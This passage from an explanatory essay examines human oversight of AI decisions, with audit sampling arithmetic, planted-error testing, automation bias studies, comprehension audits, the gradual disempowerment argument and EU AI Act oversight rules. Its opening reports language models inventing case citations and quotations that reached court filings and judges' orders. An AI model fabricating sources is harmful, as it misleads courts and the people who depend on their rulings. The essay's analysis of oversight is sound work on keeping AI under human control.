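Courts have also had to deal with AI errors in their own work. Lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted documents citing cases that a language model made up. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions from around the world about such documents. A model can produce a false citation in a second, and the other side then has to search for the case to find out that it doesn't exist.

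Some invented cases have ended up in judges' orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the judge had signed it. When the wife appealed, the same lawyer defended the order with a brief that cited more invented cases. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500.

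In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including made-up quotations. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. The judges' offices had issued both drafts before finishing their usual reviews.

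These errors came to light because each case had an opponent with a reason to look. Such errors are less likely to be caught in a tribunal where the appellant has no lawyer. Nobody knows how many orders contain fabrications that no one has challenged. As with made-up references in research papers, software could catch most of the crude errors before a judge signs an order, but checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for is harder.

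### Will society lose control or adapt?

Most outside checks rely on other institutions still working properly. Writers disagree about what will happen if those institutions all delegate to AI at once.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems weaken people's expertise, bypass the usual process of reaching decisions and isolate people from one another. They call current AI systems a "death sentence" for institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarizes their view that AI does most of this damage while working as intended, rather than through misuse. Their closing warning is milder than their title, since it describes what will happen "without rules".

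Their case rests mainly on how AI systems work and what institutions need. This offers reasons why the harms might occur together, but it can't establish how large they will be or whether rules would prevent them. Robodebt also complicates the argument because it shows that an institution can fail in these ways without AI. The scheme relied on simple division, and officials still ignored expert advice, misled the Ombudsman and dismissed concerns from their own staff. AI might make such failures more common, but showing that would require comparing institutions that adopted it with similar ones that did not.

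*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process with no obvious moment of failure. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over more of these roles, those in charge would have less reason to respond to what people want, and people would have fewer ways to pressure them. Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. Losing influence in one area could also make people lose it faster in another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to shape the law.

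This argument is also largely theoretical, though there is some historical support for it. For instance, governments funded by oil often depend less on their citizens' consent than governments funded by taxes. The evidence from Robodebt is mixed. Automation removed the staff who used to examine each discrepancy and might have objected. But some employees did object and managers ignored them, so keeping people in the process doesn't guarantee they will have any influence.

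Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to transform society because organizations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology improves fast. Their main evidence is historical. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around it. Slow adoption would give institutions time to learn from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to avoid AI they can't control, because using it would be bad for business.

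Institutions learned from the two scandals, but only after the harm was done. Michigan now requires trained staff to decide fraud cases, and Australia has changed how departments prepare proposals for Cabinet and respond to the Ombudsman. Some recent AI adoption has also been much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. The Home Office gave AI summaries to every asylum caseworker within about 16 months of the end of a small trial, less time than Australia took to abandon averaging after Carney's first ruling. The argument about incentives is weaker for governments than for companies, because claimants can't take their business elsewhere and, in Michigan, false accusations brought in money.

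A fourth view is that AI will strengthen outside checks. A reporter could search a million pages of records in an afternoon, an auditor could read every decision instead of a sample, and a claimant without a lawyer could get help understanding a refusal. Some real examples predate today's models. In 2016 volunteers in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor, which used software to search the expense claims of members of Congress and publicly flag suspicious ones.

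The volunteers could do this because Brazil publishes the claims. The tribunal kept Carney's rulings private, so AI would not have helped a reporter find them. If the tribunal had published them, an ordinary keyword search might have been enough. AI help with appeals could also make things worse by adding cases to a tribunal that can't handle the ones it has. AI is therefore most likely to help where outsiders can already get the records and somebody has time to act on what they find.

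AI developers also disagree about how much to hand over. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give superintelligent AI decision-making power and think humanity should do so in many cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly argued for keeping people in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting it govern society from letting it carry out a task such as driving a car.

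Robodebt is hard to place on either side of that line. Calculating what one person owes is a task, but applying the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of people and making each of them disprove the result is much closer to governing.

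## Which measures keep checking effective?

Australia's government kept averaging people's incomes for 32 months after a tribunal member ruled that averages could not prove a debt. An institution that catches its own errors can act sooner, but an overloaded one has little time to look for them. In the earlier example, the benefits office has 4,000 staff hours a month. Staff spend 2,500 of them deciding 5,000 claims and 1,250 checking another 5,000 that the AI decides. That leaves 250 hours to improve the checks.

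### Random audits

Suppose that a share f of the AI's decisions would fail a careful check. A decision picked at random passes with probability 1 − f, so n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a probability P of finding at least one failure, the office needs

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = P

which rearranges to

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Rounded up to whole checks, this gives:

| Failure rate | Checks for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Checks for a 99% chance |
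|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula, so an office with a million claims needs no more checks than one with 10,000. But f is the share of decisions that auditors would mark as wrong, which is the error rate times their detection rate. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong and auditors catch 60% of the errors, f is 3%, and a 99% chance of catching at least one error takes 152 checks, instead of the 90 needed if auditors caught every error. If the checklist leaves out a kind of error, as the one for veterans' death benefits did, auditors won't find it however many claims they check.

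One failure shows only that failures exist. To estimate how common they are, the office can use the share p of its sample that failed:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

The Home Office's specialists judged 45 of 203 asylum summaries faulty. If they picked the summaries at random, this suggests a failure rate of about 22%, give or take 6 points. The margin would be almost the same whether the tool had produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But if it had produced 7,000, about 1,550 would have been faulty, and the audit would have found only 45 of them. A random audit can give managers good reason to withdraw a tool while doing almost nothing for the people whose cases the tool has already affected.

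Detecting a moderate rise in the error rate takes a larger sample than detecting a very large one. Suppose the AI's error rate is normally 2%, and the office makes 400 checks a month that miss nothing. It would expect to find 8 errors a month. If it investigated whenever it found 13 or more, it would have a false alarm about one month in sixteen, and it would detect a doubling to 4% within a month about four times in five. The checks would take 100 hours a month at 15 minutes each.

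Checking suspicious cases turns up more errors per hour than checking random ones, so managers may be tempted to replace the random cases. But the failure rate among suspicious cases is a poor guide to the failure rate in the rest of the work. Bodkin and colleagues recommend selecting cases both ways and reporting the results separately.

### Planted errors

Auditors can estimate what share of errors they miss by planting some. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how many threats they catch. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught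 88% of the planted images.

For a benefits office, planting errors may be most useful as a way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The number of errors they find could be the same for a good AI whose reviewers catch 60% of its errors and a bad one whose reviewers catch 10%. Planting ten errors would usually reveal the difference, because reviewers would find about six in the first case and one in the second.

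It is less clear that planted errors help people find real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

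These results make sense if planted errors mainly make reviewers more willing to raise a query. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims and a 1% error rate, undoing the reviewers' reluctance would catch 34 more errors a month but cause about 1,350 more needless queries. A few planted errors may not even reduce that reluctance, since Caruso and colleagues found that feedback was associated with greater reluctance when targets stayed rare. If the AI erred in 1% of cases, raising the share of faulty files to 10% would require one planted file for every ten real ones. For 5,000 decisions, this would add 125 hours of reading, or half of the office's spare time. Twenty planted files a month, enough for a rough measurement, would take five hours to read.

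The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's planted images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. A screener who learns to spot the fakes will score well without necessarily getting better at finding weapons.

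An office could make the same mistake by planting only misread payslips, which are easy to invent. Its reviewers might catch nearly all of them and still miss a childcare receipt that the AI left out. Real mistakes found through appeals would make better tests, if staff copied them into new files. Someone also has to remove every planted error before money goes to the wrong family.

The results are of little use if nobody collects them. GAO (2016) recommended that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, get complete results from each airport and analyze them nationally, and the TSA agreed.

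### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer tends to look where the AI looked. In *Automation*, Skitka measured this effect in eighty students who flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it.

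The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They still followed the aid on about four of the six occasions when it contradicted the gauges. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall than students without the aid, 88.7 against 83.7. The aid was usually right, so removing it for everyone would have reduced the number of correct responses.

A benefits office could hide the AI's answer until the clerk has decided the claim. This should help most with catching omissions, because the clerk has to work out what belongs in the file. But deciding a claim takes 30 minutes, while checking one takes 15. Doing this for all 5,000 AI decisions would take 2,500 hours, as long as deciding them without an AI. Doing it for a random 5% would take 125 hours.

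Having clerks answer before they see the AI's answer also works only if they keep their own answers when they are right. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered alone first, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers after seeing wrong advice. An office can avoid this by recording the clerk's first answer and sending the claim to someone else if the AI's answer differs. If clerks with enough time get 4% of claims wrong and the AI gets 6% wrong, and their errors are independent, their answers would differ on about one claim in ten.

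Prompts and training have had mixed results. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than people who were only prompted to verify. It also cites experiments in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. These findings are more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent the bias, but they could both be true, since training may reduce the bias without preventing it.

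Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose matching the effort of review to the case. Reviewers could approve routine decisions easily but would have to write a justification for uncertain or important ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests would lead to *alarm fatigue*, in which people approve everything out of habit. The proposal is untested, and it depends on knowing which cases are uncertain, though Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong. An AI that has overlooked a receipt has no basis for marking the case as uncertain, so some of the extra scrutiny should fall on randomly chosen cases.

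### Holding reviewers accountable

Reminding people that they are responsible is easy, but it may not make them check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment as evidence that people who feel accountable verify more and show less automation bias. However, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to how professional pilots performed. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did better, but they may simply have been more conscientious, and reminders from management can't necessarily make other people so.

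Kupfer and colleagues tested a reminder in hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. An AI dashboard rated the applicants and made three mistakes each time. It overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. One group got a warning that such systems make errors. Another learned that the law made them responsible for checking, and that they would have to justify their choices. The table shows results for the first job, except for the self-ratings, which cover both:

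| Group | Detailed pages opened | Correct choices (of 5) | Own rating of their decisions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 | 3.72 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.16 |

The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose significantly better. The warning led people to open more pages and think more highly of their decisions, but their decisions did not improve significantly. An office that judged the warning by its reviewers' confidence would have overestimated how well it worked.

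The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group got more than 80% of choices right. People who checked more generally chose better. In an earlier flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, holding people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy led them to check more and make better decisions. They also mention research in which accountability helped when people had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the result.

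Based on that distinction, the rule could require clerks to record which document confirms the income and where the file mentions children, instead of signing a statement that the decision is correct. This might take a minute or two per claim. Clerks might copy the page numbers from the AI, just as clerks rewarded for opening files might not read them. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors and pointing out the ones people miss, which would show whether clerks really made the checks they recorded.

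### Regular work without the AI

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that organizations occasionally give people tasks the AI would normally do, accepting small inefficiencies to keep skills from fading. For beginners, they propose software that tracks what each person can do and assigns work just beyond it, with the AI giving less help as the person improves. They consider this better than having trainees watch an AI work.

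No trial has tested any of this. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how quickly skills fade, and nobody has compared practice schedules. There is some theoretical support from Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which fixing the share of work that people delegate removes the tipping point beyond which they lose the skill altogether. But in Gan and Gan's simulation, an organization with an excellent checker did better on average by giving up practice.

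The price is lower if practice doubles as an audit. Suppose that the office replaces four of its 40 reviewers each year, and that each newcomer needs to decide 100 ordinary claims a month for a year. It could take 400 random claims a month from the AI's half, have the newcomers decide them without seeing the AI's answers, and have an experienced clerk correct the results:

| | Hours a month |
|---|---|
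| Newcomers decide 400 claims (30 minutes each) | 200 |
| Experienced clerks correct them (15 minutes each) | 100 |
| Saved because these claims no longer need an ordinary check | −100 |
| Net cost | 200 |

This fits within the 250 spare hours, and a random sample of 400 claims would also usually reveal a doubled error rate. The experienced clerks should see the newcomer's answer but not the AI's, or the comparison will be less informative. Newcomers will probably take longer than 30 minutes at first.

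Overloaded managers are likely to cancel training when the backlog grows. They have less reason to cancel this kind, because every practice claim also produces a decision for a real family. But they might give newcomers the claims at the top of the pile, and then the sample would no longer be random.

### Limiting how much enters review

All of these measures take reviewers' time. Naito proposes protecting that time by limiting what reaches reviewers, without anyone having to judge which submissions are good. In his design, a score estimates how much work each submission will cause, and a cap limits reviewers' hours, for example to 100 a week. Anyone who wants to submit more or longer documents than the usual allowance must verify their identity and spend their own time waiting, so that wealthy applicants can't buy their way past the limit.

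The score uses only features that software can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references:

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count divided by the typical count in that field, and each w is a weight. With all weights at 1, an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10. Without the "max", its low page and reference counts would offset its high claim count and reduce its score to 0.4.

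Patent offices have some experience with such limits. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have grown longer for two decades at offices that charge for claims but have no effective charge for length. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

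Naito's cap guarantees that reviewers never have to hurry, but submitters may wait a long time, because the queue grows whenever more work arrives than the cap allows. He argues that this is still an improvement, because people can see a queue and argue about it, while they can't see reviewers paying less attention. In his simulation, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The simulation uses assumed values, and the advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to get around the limits within about six years.

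A benefits office can't control how many people apply, but it could limit how many AI decisions take effect to the number its staff can check. Suppose the AI could decide 3,000 more claims a month than staff can check. If 6% of those decisions were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of the errors, holding the decisions for review would catch 108 errors and delay 2,820 correct decisions. For food assistance, paying at once and auditing a sample would probably do less harm. A cap makes far more sense for fraud accusations like Michigan's, because people lose nothing if the agency takes longer to accuse them.

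### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want to test whether people understand the work they approve. Their *comprehension audit* is meant for companies that use AI to develop AI. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model learns. They study it without telling the team responsible, then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The team answers questions for up to about 90 minutes, as in an oral exam. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.

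The team has to explain thoroughly how the work is designed, what the code does and why they made the choices they did. They need a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. One person need not know everything, but for each important aspect somebody on the team must be able to answer. Auditors then choose one of three grades:

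- A pass may come with optional suggestions.
- A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing a gap in a less critical area, or one left by a colleague's departure.
- A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap.

A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

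Publishing statistics on productivity or code review does not commit a company to any action, whereas these audits can halt work. That power also creates a reason to weaken them. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may hesitate to stop a release, and a company racing its competitors may press them to lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues propose independent oversight of the auditors, and think that legal mandates covering all competitors would protect the standard best. They also propose short notice, so that teams have less time to cram, and a ban on using the results in performance reviews, so that individuals are not made scapegoats.

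Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work deserved to fail. The pilot would take two auditors about 1,000 hours in total over three months, and company staff about 150 hours. If it found no problems, that could mean the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. Planting a few pieces of work that the team had deliberately not studied would help distinguish between these explanations.

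A sample of this size is much better at finding widespread ignorance than isolated cases. Seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly expose a company whose staff couldn't explain 25% of their work, but if they couldn't explain 5%, the audits would have only a 58% chance of finding a failure. Staff can also understand a design and still be wrong about it, and the proposed rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures.

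A simpler version might suit a benefits office. A senior clerk could pick a claim that a colleague approved that morning and ask them why the family got no childcare deduction. Seventeen 15-minute conversations between two people would take less than nine hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues leave extending the idea beyond AI research for future work.

### What the law can require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from December 2027, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal effects.

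Neither law sets a coverage or detection rate. Naito adds that oversight mandates specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity will keep up with the volume. Article 14 is more precise about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It usually requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. Separate confirmation makes sense because two-person crews in a flight simulation cited by Kupfer and colleagues were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

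Ben Green, who published a survey of oversight policies in 2022, argues that such duties can make things worse because a promise of human oversight can legitimize a flawed system. A government can adopt the system and point to the person overseeing it as the safeguard, and that person takes the blame if the system fails. Green wants agencies to show first that using an algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence for the kind of oversight they propose. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

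One reply is that human oversight can work under the right conditions. Bodkin and colleagues cite Sterz and colleagues (2024), who conclude that a morally responsible person with fitting intentions is generally suitable for reducing the risks of high-risk AI. But an overloaded office lacks time and expertise, which good intentions don't supply. A better reply is that even a vague duty of oversight gives people something to enforce. Kupfer and colleagues point out that rejected job applicants could claim that an automated system had screened them out because human oversight was insufficient. The duty strengthens their case, but they would still have to find out how little checking took place.

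Green's objection is strongest against duties that a signature can satisfy and much weaker against duties that require evidence. Regulators have written the second kind before. Nuclear plant operators in the United States must pass licensing exams. EU rules require screeners at many European airports who catch too few of the planted images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Article 14 sets no such minimum for the people who oversee an AI.
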